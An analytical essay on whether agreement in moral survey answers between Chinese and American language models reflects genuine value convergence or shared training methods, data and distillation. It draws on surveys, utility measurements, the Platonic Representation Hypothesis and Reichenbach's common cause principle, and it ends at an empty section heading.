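# Shared training methods and shared training content as confounds in claims of value convergence between AI models

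## How language models are trained and where Chinese and American models agree on values

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, under different laws and for different customers. Yet when researchers ask the models what is right, wrong or tolerable, the Chinese and American ones often answer alike. This similarity, called cross-bloc agreement here, is an observation that still needs an explanation. Some people take it as evidence for value convergence, the claim that separately built models come to have the same values for a reason that would also apply to models from other builders.

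The argument is weak where it assumes that the models were trained separately. The companies use much the same methods and similar kinds of text, and they sometimes use one another's models to train or grade their own. When two pupils of the same teacher give the same answer, their agreement is weaker evidence for it than agreement between two strangers would be. How far this comparison holds depends on what the companies share, and judging that requires knowing how they make a model.

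### Method and content, stage by stage

A training method is the rule that turns data and rewards into the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it responds. Training content is whatever indicates which answers the model should give or prefer: texts, example answers, preference labels, judges' scores and written principles. As a rough test, anything that can be described in full without mentioning a single question or answer is method rather than content. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Olmo 3*, where they describe each stage as having its own recipe of "training data and method". Olmo 3 is a family of American models from the Allen Institute for AI, and it is a useful example because the team published its data and code along with the finished models.

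Training starts with pretraining. Developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). The training method consists of next-token prediction, the optimiser and the transformer, which is the network design behind most leading models according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The training content is the text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage, from sources that include crawled web text and academic papers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a recent Chinese model family, reports more than 32 trillion tokens from web pages, mathematics, code and long documents such as scientific papers. The two collections differ about fivefold in size but appear to contain similar kinds of text. Pretraining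 produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained as an assistant.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes as training on curated pairs of prompt and response to encourage traits like instruction following. The method barely changes, since the model still learns to predict text, but the content changes a lot because the text is now answers to questions. People or models write these answers, which partly determine how an assistant handles a dangerous request or a moral question. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, the team gathered about 2.3 million examples, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, wrote the responses to the chat and safety prompts. The team then filtered out examples with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning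 chains", and the second filter directly changed the value content of the training data.

Preference optimisation makes a model more likely to produce preferred answers than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between answers, and their choices are used to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. The language model is then trained using those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. Neither method's formula determines which answer is better, so that judgement has to come from whoever ranks the answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, nobody ranked them. A large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated the preferred answer to each of 200,000 prompts and a much smaller Qwen model generated the rejected one, on the theory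 that the new model learns from the difference in quality.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for the stages after pretraining, shows that developers can choose the algorithm, prompts and reward model separately. It uses GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its developers took prompts from a public preference dataset without training on its preference labels, and scored all the answers with an open reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3. With a different reward model, the same algorithm and prompts could reinforce quite different answers.

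The remaining method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the ranking with a check. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes this method and RLHF as having the same objective, the expected reward, but different sources of reward. RLHF uses a network trained on people's preferences, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a rule that compares the output with a reference answer. For Olmo 3, a program checks mathematical answers against the correct ones and runs computer code against test cases. These tasks have little to do with values, but about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts at this stage were general chat, for which a Qwen3 model scored each answer between 0 and 1. DeepSeek similarly uses rules for tasks that rules can check. For the rest, the developers supply written rubrics and the model being trained judges its own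 answers, with only a small set of human annotations.

Outsiders know much more about training methods than about training content. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the learning rate to two significant figures but describes the pretraining text only by broad category. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public knows little about how companies develop most advanced models, and that disclosure of training data is limited and inconsistent. Anyone explaining why two models agree therefore has to guess at much of the training content.

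### What counts as a model's values

In this literature, "values" means regularities in a model's answers. Researchers give the model a questionnaire written for people, describe a dilemma and ask what one should do, or have it choose between pairs of outcomes many times and work out a ranking from the choices. These methods require only that the answers form a stable pattern, not that the model hold values as a person does. The pattern can be sensitive to wording, language and whatever the developers have taught the model to say about itself.

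In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, Segerer (2025) gave a 40-item questionnaire to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1. All three rated benevolence and concern for the wider world highly, but DeepSeek rated power and achievement lower than the others did. Segerer is inclined to attribute this difference to Chinese collectivism. DeepSeek's written explanations were mostly that an AI has no personal ambitions, so the difference may instead come from a different idea of how a chatbot should talk about itself, a possibility Segerer also acknowledges.

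### Twenty models, two surveys

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two countries' models. It tests whether ten models from American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) as a group answer like Americans, and whether ten from Chinese companies (including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot) answer like people in China.

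The team used two surveys. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0 has 36 statements, such as "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country", and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each describes them. The statements fall into six groups: Care, Equality, Proportionality, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. From the World Values Survey, a large international poll, the team took 19 items that ask how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The actions include divorce, euthanasia, the death penalty and terrorism. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, with prompts that told it to respond as a Chinese person, as an American or with no nationality specified. The team ran each of these six combinations 20 times and averaged the answers. The human data came from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents for the first survey, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American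 respondents for the second.

To compare a model with a person, the team first standardised each set of ratings to a mean of 0, so that a habit of giving high marks to everything would not affect the comparison. They then treated the two sets as vectors *u* and *v* and computed the cosine of the angle between them, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|). With standardised ratings, this equals the correlation, which is 1 if the model and the person rank and space the items identically and 0 if their ratings have no linear relation.

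Haslett and colleagues report that all 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average .30 lower than their similarity to American ones. If Chinese models leaned towards Chinese people, this gap should be much smaller for them, but it was about .285 in Chinese models and .315 in American ones (the interaction coefficient for respondent nationality and model origin was .03). On the moral questionnaire, the team found no significant difference between Chinese and American models (p > .7).

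Asking in Chinese helped a little, and so did telling the model that it was Chinese. The team measured how much similarity rises when the language, the persona or the model's origin matches the respondent's nationality:

| What matches the respondent's nationality | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the survey | .017 | .042 |
| Persona in the prompt | .014 | .038 |
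| Country where the model was made | .004 | .008 |

Switching from English to Chinese raises a model's similarity to Chinese respondents and lowers its similarity to Americans, so the gap between the two similarities changes by twice the figure shown. On the World Values Survey, that change is about .08, compared with a gap of around .3. A single line in the prompt has nearly as large an effect, and both effects are several times larger than that of building the model in another country.

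The −.30 and the .03 come from only 15 of the 20 models. The other five (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and ERNIE-4.5) refused some World Values Survey items, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 runs, and the team excluded them from the main analysis of that survey. More of them answered when the prompt included a persona, and an analysis that excluded only three models produced the same pattern for the individual questions. However, training also teaches models to refuse, and a model's refusal to discuss abortion does not show that it agrees with others about it.

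On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents. Perhaps Americans differ less among themselves on these items, so almost any sensible set of answers would look somewhat American. Haslett and colleagues checked and found that the tilt toward Americans was substantially greater in every one of the 20 models than in the Chinese average. The questionnaire therefore doesn't explain the models' whole tilt, but it probably accounts for part of the raw gap.

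The six Care items on the moral questionnaire, which concern sparing others emotional and physical harm, produced about a third of the tilt. Americans and models gave these items their highest ratings, while Chinese respondents gave them average ones. Removing the items shrank the gap of about .175 by .056, and this reduction did not differ between Chinese and American models. No single question on the World Values Survey mattered as much. Models and Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and improper claims to government benefits less justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones.

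The two surveys should not be counted as two measurements of the same thing. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used three language models to sort World Values Survey items under the moral foundations, then compared the resulting country scores with the moral questionnaire's. Across 15 countries, the scores matched well for Loyalty, Authority and Purity, but the match was weak or negative for the other foundations, including Care. The sorting may be at fault, but for now the Care result should probably rest on the moral questionnaire alone.

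### Where the agreement runs out

Two models can both be closer in values to Americans than to Chinese people and still differ from each other. *AI Bias*, which also uses World Values Survey items, reports meaningful differences between GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, and finds that the language of the question often matters more than the choice of model. These results are compatible with those of Haslett and colleagues, whose measure compares models with people but does not compare models directly with each other.

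Sometimes the differences between models are the opposite of what their national origins would suggest. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) tested four models on 12 Chinese social values, including patriotism and dedication. When asked in the same language, all four showed the same trend across the values. For most values, Mistral, a French model, showed the strongest support and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed the weakest.

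On the political topics of press freedom, minority rights and human rights, however, CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* finds that Chinese models follow their government's official positions, even when the question concerns Estonia or Mongolia. Haslett and colleagues were unlikely to detect this. They chose their 19 items partly because other parts of the World Values Survey, including questions about political regimes, lack answers from Chinese respondents. Their result covers private morality, where the Chinese state may have had less reason to intervene.

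### Two causes in one phrase

Haslett and colleagues say they can only speculate about why a Chinese company's model would answer like an American, because the companies disclose so little. One possible reason is that about half the text on the web is in English, and developers want as much text as they can get. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models, but that would not explain why those models lean American. Developers also commonly fine-tune models to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. Avoiding harm is nearly the definition of Care, so this could account for the results on the moral questionnaire. It is a weaker explanation for the World Values Survey results, because a model can't apply the rule to smacking a child or having casual sex until someone decides whether these count as harm.

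They think a deliberate choice by the Chinese companies is a less likely explanation than the influence of "standard training methods and available training data". That phrase combines two causes, method and content. Reinforcement learning is a method, while English web text is content. Harmlessness, which they discuss as part of fine-tuning, is also content, because it is a standard for grading answers that is usually used with the method but doesn't have to be. If the methods alone produced the high Care ratings, a company that ran the same algorithms on other texts, with graders who cared more about loyalty than about harm, would get those ratings too. If the content produced them, the company would get different ratings. The comparison of 20 finished models cannot show which cause was responsible, because both method and content shaped every model.

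## Four hypotheses about why models' values might converge

Whether shared training methods or shared training content produced the agreement matters more for some claims of convergence than for others. Someone who expects AI systems' values to converge may mean that every sufficiently intelligent system, including those nobody has built, will share the same values, or only that models from a few Chinese and American companies will keep resembling each other over the next few years. At least two more claims lie in between. The four differ in which systems they cover, how developers train those systems, and on what content.

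| Hypothesis | Systems it covers | Training method | Training content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Any sufficiently capable reasoner | Any | Any |
| Method | Models made by present methods | Present methods | Any that is varied enough |
| Human-record | Models that learn well from human writing | Any that learns the writing well | Any large sample of human writing |
| Forecast | Future Chinese and American models | Whatever the companies use | Whatever the companies use |

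If the reasoning hypothesis is true, the method and human-record hypotheses are also true of models that reason well enough. The reverse doesn't follow, because even if every model that learns from human writing ends up with the same values, a system that has never read any might not.

### What a capable reasoner would value

The reasoning hypothesis is that any sufficiently capable reasoner reaches the same values, regardless of its training. The idea is much older than AI. Immanuel Kant held that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that calling something a reason to act implies that all fully rational agents would want the act done in those circumstances. Derek Parfit made a more modest claim in *On What Matters* (2011), that people who knew the relevant facts, had thought carefully about the arguments and were free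 of distorting influences would have similar moral beliefs.

One argument for this view is that much moral disagreement seems to come from factual mistakes and self-interest. Defenders of slavery had false beliefs about enslaved people and had money at stake. Better reasoning should remove errors like these. However, the people whose views converged on slavery also shared an evolved psychology, including sympathy and resentment, so their agreement is weak evidence about a reasoner without these emotions.

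The best-known denial is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligent machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It could use all its intelligence to get more computers and calculate more digits without needing to care about anything else.

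The two sides partly mean different things by reasoning. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, whereas Kant and Smith mean a fuller rationality that includes responding to moral reasons. If "capable" includes moral insight by definition, the reasoning hypothesis is trivially true, but it does not apply to a machine that plans better than anyone and lacks that insight. The substantive disagreement is over whether great skill at planning brings moral insight, and whether that insight would move the machine to act. Parfit's claim would not settle the second question, since a machine might hold the right moral beliefs and not act on them.

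Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. It therefore contradicts the reasoning hypothesis but is compatible with the other three.

A clear counterexample to the reasoning hypothesis would be a system that matches the best models at mathematics, science and planning, has different values, and keeps them after considering the arguments against them. The capability test has to exclude moral questions, because otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss any system with different values as not capable enough.

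Agreement among current assistants is poor evidence for the hypothesis, because preference optimisation has already taught them which moral answers to give. Asking about an invented case, such as whether a mining company may enslave an alien species, doesn't solve this, since a trained habit of avoiding harm would apply to aliens too. The models' written reasons don't help much either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of moral explanations from 13 models, proposes "moral ventriloquism", the hypothesis that alignment training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. If so, a model could sound as if it had worked out a conclusion when it had learned the conclusion and the style of argument together.

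### Present methods and the human record

The method hypothesis is that models trained with current methods reach the same values from any adequately varied content. This requires the methods to favour some values over others. Perhaps certain values are simpler to learn, or make it easier to satisfy many different graders at once.

Developers could test this by using one recipe to train two models on different bodies of varied content, where the writers and graders of one hold different values from those of the other. If the models' values differed in the same way, that would count against the hypothesis. As with "capable", somebody has to define "adequately varied" before the experiment. Otherwise, supporters of the hypothesis could dismiss any contrary result by calling the dataset too narrow.

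The human-record hypothesis attributes convergence to the human writing that models are trained on. People everywhere write about promises, children, revenge and death, and perhaps any large sample of their writing contains the same values, which a model picks up if it learns the sample well. If so, changing the training algorithm would not change the values a model learns, but replacing the human writing with an alien literature would.

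The words "any large sample" matter because if two companies train on the same crawl of the web, their models' agreement is evidence about only one sample. Two models that predict text equally well but have different values would be evidence against this hypothesis if they learned from large samples with no overlap (one mostly Chinese, say, and the other mostly English). So would base models that disagree and come to agree only after developers train them as assistants, because the writing alone would then not be producing the agreement.

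### Utility convergence

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of convergence, comparing models with one another instead of with people. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each prompt presented two outcomes, asked which the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The team asked about each pair in both orders, because models without a clear preference tend to pick the same letter every time. In most experiments, they repeated each prompt ten times. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm chose the most informative ones, mainly those where the two outcomes seemed close in value and had so far appeared in few comparisons.

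The team then worked out a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome *x* as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Fitting this formula to the choices gives a list of 500 means for each language model. The fit was better for larger models, whose choices were more consistent. They rarely preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and then *z* to *x*, and for the largest ones the rate of such cycles was below 1%.

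To see whether the lists agreed, Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between every pair of models and sorted the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Similarity rose substantially with the score. They also grouped each model with its four nearest neighbours in MMLU score and found that utilities varied less within the group as scores rose. They call this pattern utility convergence and suggest that extensive pretraining on overlapping data is the likely cause.

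They did not test that suggestion. Every model on their list is a chat model, so training as an assistant could also have produced the pattern. Most of the models also belong to two families. The main text mentions 23 models, but the appendix names 33, of which 14 are versions of Alibaba's Qwen and nine are versions of Meta's Llama. Alibaba is the only Chinese developer, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

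Part of the rise in measured agreement may come from a fall in noise. Weaker models choose less consistently, so their fitted utilities contain more random error, which lowers their measured similarity to every other model. A standard statistical formula gives the observed correlation as the true correlation times √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements (the share of variation that isn't error). Suppose that two models' real preferences correlate at 0.8, whatever their size. The observed correlation would be 0.4 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.76 with reliabilities of 0.95, so measured agreement would almost double with no change in values. Noise can't explain why the capable models agree as much as they do, but it makes the upward trend much weaker evidence of converging values.

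*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that larger models' performance varies less on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. It leaves the same two possibilities open: larger models may be converging on a moral profile that reflects their training data, or each may be growing more consistent without sharing a single value system with the others.

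Models may also agree mostly on easy cases. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models from the United States, France and China, but had the models choose while working on a task such as a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ordering of outcome categories held. Rankings within categories changed substantially, and the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but such a figure now seems to depend as much on the prompt as on the model. The stable rankings are ones like preferring less poverty to an asteroid strike, and explaining why models agree on those doesn't require a theory of convergence.

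### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

To support their guess about pretraining, Mazeika and colleagues argue by analogy that since large models come to describe the world in similar ways, they may also come to evaluate it in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for the first half of this analogy. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The paper proposes that networks with different objectives and different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one is trained on images and another on text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners know the world only by its shadows. In the hypothesis, images and sentences are the shadows, and better models recover more of the world that produces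 them.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three pressures towards convergence. First, training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work well enough for all of them. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and the paper predicts that this tendency grows with model size.

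A mathematical argument shows how the convergence could work in an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each kind of data records every event under its own unique label, so no information is lost. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At its best, the similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* equals, up to a constant,

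log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ]

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Relabelling events doesn't change how often they occur together. A network that sees only pictures and a network that sees only captions would therefore learn the same similarities.

Huh and colleagues measured alignment between real models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. Their score is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. It rose with the quality of the language model, but only to 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong alignment.

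Critics have since questioned both the trend and the score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some measures of similarity rise by chance as networks get wider, and that deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to search for the best match. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the pairing of images and captions and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, the correlation between language-model capability and a common measure of global similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart items are, and they regard this as refining the original hypothesis.

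Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. With 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. They also found that the improvement with stronger language models levels off for recent ones. In their view, image and text models share broad categories but organise the detail within them differently. The dispute is still open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) observes that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what models are supposed to converge to.

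Chinese and American language models are an easier case for convergence than image and text models, since they both learn from text. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind stays stable as the collection grows. But agreement between such models also proves the least. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* explains that models trained on the same data may grow alike because they all get better at capturing its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different data is better evidence that they have found something in the world.

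*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) somewhat supports the method hypothesis. It analyses a simplified network that can reach perfect alignment of representations, even though most of the solutions with the lowest possible error are not aligned. If real networks are similar, fitting the data does not fully explain alignment, and the training algorithm is an obvious candidate for the rest of the explanation. However, the proof is about representations rather than values, which are what the method hypothesis concerns.

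### From representing values to having them

Suppose Huh and colleagues are right that capable models represent facts in the same way. Some of these facts are about what people value, so capable models would also represent human values in the same way. The claim that the models *have* the same values needs another premise, that models which represent facts in the same way will favour the same outcomes.

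The Platonic argument doesn't supply this premise. A historian can understand the values of Sparta and Athens equally well without adopting either. Language models do something similar when a prompt gives them a role. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians and computed utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A model that can answer as both Sanders and Trump represents both sets of values, so its representations alone don't determine which values it will express by default.

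Each of the first three hypotheses needs its own reason for accepting the premise. A defender of the reasoning hypothesis can say that the facts include moral facts, and that anyone who grasps them is motivated by them. The method hypothesis requires the training procedure to turn similar representations into similar preferences, regardless of what the graders want. The human-record hypothesis requires the default preferences to follow from the human writing, perhaps because the model adopts the values most common in it.

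*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) partially supports the human-record hypothesis. It finds that moral categories like those measured by the Moral Foundations Questionnaire correspond to separate directions in a model's internal representations. These directions emerge during pretraining, and later training selectively rewires them. Strengthening or weakening a direction changes the model's moral behaviour. Pretraining thus seems to supply the categories, but the weight a model gives to loyalty or care can still be adjusted afterwards. Mazeika and colleagues made a similar adjustment by training a small Llama model on about 10,000 questions, which raised its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

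The first half of the argument has a further difficulty. Huh and colleagues' proof requires that each kind of data record the same events without loss, and they accept that abstract ideas are a problem because no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Values raise another problem, even when all the data is text. Two societies may both write about parents who smack their children, one mostly alongside words like "discipline" and the other alongside words like "abuse". The statistics differ even though the event is the same, because the writers' attitudes helped produce the text, so models trained on the two literatures should converge only if the writers' values do.

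Learning to predict text also corrects a model's factual errors but not its moral ones. A model with a false picture of geography will eventually predict some text badly, whereas a model trained on the writing of a cruel society predicts it best by learning that society's cruelty accurately. Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to reproduce the biases in their data more faithfully instead of exaggerating them. For values, then, the Platonic argument implies at most that models will converge on an accurate picture of what the writers valued.

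Measuring representations more precisely may not solve this problem either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used to test the hypothesis cannot determine what a representation is about. Two models may both place "obedience" close to "virtue" because they approve of obedience, or because they have both learned that many writers approve of it.

### Agreement as a forecast

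The forecast is that Chinese and American models will go on agreeing, whatever the cause. It needs no premise about reason, algorithms or human nature. Strictly speaking, it isn't a claim of value convergence, because it gives no reason why other developers would get the same result. It may still be the most useful of the four hypotheses for someone who has to plan around the models that Chinese and American companies will release in the next few years.

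This hypothesis is also the easiest to test. Researchers can ask each new generation of models the same questions, and the forecast is wrong if the gap between the two countries' models grows by more than the usual variation between repeated runs. They have to choose the topics in advance, because agreement on private morality may not extend to human rights or press freedom.

The result would provide little evidence about the other three hypotheses. A new Chinese regulation could end the agreement by making companies train their models away from what the text had taught them, but the human-record hypothesis might still be true. The agreement could also last another decade simply because the companies kept using the same data and one another's models.

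## Confounds, mechanisms and scope conditions

The training data that Chinese and American companies share supports the forecast that their models will keep agreeing, because it helps explain why the agreement would last. The same data weakens the evidence for the reasoning hypothesis, because it could make the models agree even if reasoning had no effect on their values. Whether a shared input weakens the evidence therefore depends on the hypothesis, and the input can be a confound, a mechanism or a scope condition.

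A *confound* is a shared input that would produce the agreement even if the convergence hypothesis were false. Suppose that an American company and a Chinese company buy the same set of example answers, whose author always condemns smacking a child, and both companies' models learn to condemn it. In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from the example answers to each model's values, and these two arrows account for the agreement without the cause that the hypothesis proposes.

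A *mechanism* is a shared cause that, under the hypothesis, produces convergence. In the diagram for the human-record hypothesis, arrows run from common human experience to human writing, and from that writing to each model's values. The writing that the models share is therefore a mechanism under this hypothesis.

A *scope condition* is an input stated as given in the hypothesis. For example, water boils at 100°C at sea-level pressure, and two cooks by the sea who both measure 100°C share that pressure. Their agreement is real, but they can't tell from it what would happen on a mountain. In the diagram, arrows run from the proposed cause to each model's values, and the scope condition is a note beside the arrows about where they hold.

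### The common cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out how a shared cause produces a correlation in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. His common cause principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) presents it, applies when two events A and B happen together more often than chance would predict, so that P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B). According to the principle, either A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the simplest case of a common cause,

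P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

and the corresponding equation holds when C does not happen. In words, once someone knows whether C happened, learning about A tells them nothing more about B. Reichenbach's term for this is that C *screens off* A from B.

His example is a travelling theatre company whose two leading actors often fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. If the food is bad on 10% of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, then each is ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but the actual figure is 7.3%. Among the nights with bad food, however, one actor's illness does not help predict the other's.

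When the common cause principle is applied to language models, the events are their answers to questions. Over a long questionnaire, a Chinese model tends to condemn the same actions as an American model. If the Chinese company trained its model on the American model's outputs, the American model's answers partly caused the Chinese model's. If both companies trained on the same web pages, those pages are a common cause. The principle applies to correlations, so one matching answer isn't enough. There must be other questions on which the models might have differed.

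Convergence hypotheses propose common causes too. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines stepping on several scales from different manufacturers that all read 300 pounds. The person's weight is the common cause of the readings, and they are good evidence of it because there is no reason to think the scales share a fault. If they all contained the same defective spring, they could agree on the wrong weight. So showing that two models' values have a common cause does not refute convergence unless the cause is also shown to be more like the defective spring than the person's weight.

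Removing one common cause may not remove a correlation, because another may remain. If researchers kept distilled outputs out of two models' training and the models still agreed, web pages in both training sets might be the reason. Some correlations need no common cause. The philosopher Elliott Sober gives the example of sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, which have both risen over the centuries. If Chinese and American models both became more tolerant of divorce with each release, the two trends would be similarly weak evidence of a connection, much weaker than agreement question by question.

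### Why adjusting for a mechanism is an error

Statistics alone cannot show whether a shared input is a confound or a mechanism. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, then Y screens off X from Z, just as it would if Y caused both X and Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these two structures imply the same pattern of dependence among the variables.

This is a problem because researchers usually adjust for a confound, either by comparing only cases where it is the same or by discounting the agreement it could have produced. If the factor is a mechanism instead, adjusting for it removes the effect they are trying to measure. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether smoking shortens lives should not compare smokers only with non-smokers whose lungs are equally damaged, because lung damage is one of the ways smoking shortens lives.

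Suppose someone claims that wanting to build a useful assistant makes models' values converge because it leads developers to the same training recipe. Say that 90% of developers who want a useful assistant adopt the recipe, but only 10% of other developers do, and that a model puts care for others first with probability 0.8 under the recipe and 0.2 without it. Then 74% of models from developers who want a useful assistant put care for others first (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), compared with 26% of the rest. A critic who looked only at developers using the recipe would find 80% in both groups and wrongly conclude that wanting a useful assistant made no difference.

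We can avoid this error by looking at the order of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition* summarises the theory of causation that Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes developed, in which C causes E if C makes E more likely and no event earlier than C, or simultaneous with it, screens off E from C. The recipe comes after the wish for a useful assistant, so the wish can still be a cause of the values even though the recipe screens it off from them.

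The claim still needs evidence that the wish leads to this particular recipe. Good evidence would be that developers found the recipe independently, or that they tried others and got worse assistants. But perhaps one company published it and the rest copied it because it was available. In that case, a recipe that taught different values might have spread just as easily, and the shared recipe would be a confound after all. The true history is probably a mixture of the two.

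### Galton's problem

Anthropologists faced a similar problem in the nineteenth century. Edward Tylor compared marriage customs in some 350 societies and argued that customs found together unusually often must be causally connected. In 1889, Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have borrowed their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source. If so, they were not independent cases, and Tylor had less evidence than he thought. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), a paper about comparing languages, explains that researchers now understand Galton's problem as a kind of autocorrelation, in which closely related cases resemble each other more than distantly related ones do.

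According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both seem to come from a dish that the Moors made in thirteenth-century Iberia. Sephardic Jews took the recipe to Britain in the sixteenth century, and Portuguese traders took it to Japan. Someone unaware of this borrowing might mistake the similarity for evidence that distant societies tend to discover battered seafood for themselves.

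Haslett and colleagues tested twenty models, but these are not twenty independent cases. The ten American models came from only four companies, and models from the same company probably share much of their training. Companies also borrow from one another. The American Olmo 3 team, for example, used answers from Chinese models in training.

Anthropologists, biologists and linguists first tried to solve Galton's problem by choosing samples of unrelated cases. Biologists later developed methods that keep related cases and account for their family tree. *Phylogenetic typology* (2021) applies this idea to languages. It assumes that when a language splits, the two daughter languages start out the same and then change independently. Since nobody knows the exact tree, the method averages over many possible ones.

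Neither solution works well for language models. Unrelated models are hard to find because most developers train on web text. Models also don't change independently after their histories diverge, because the next version of one may be trained on the outputs of the other. Their lineages look more like a network than a tree, and developers don't disclose most of the links.

Galton's problem is also an imperfect analogy for value convergence. Tylor was asking whether certain customs occur together, and borrowing made him overcount the cases where they did. With value convergence, the question is why the models have the same values, and borrowing could be the entire answer. Borrowing is also less damaging in anthropology because a society can abandon a borrowed custom, so if it keeps the custom for centuries, the custom may serve some purpose there. A language model keeps the values it was given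 until its developer changes them, so their persistence is not evidence that they suit the model.

### Ancestry, parallel evolution and convergent evolution

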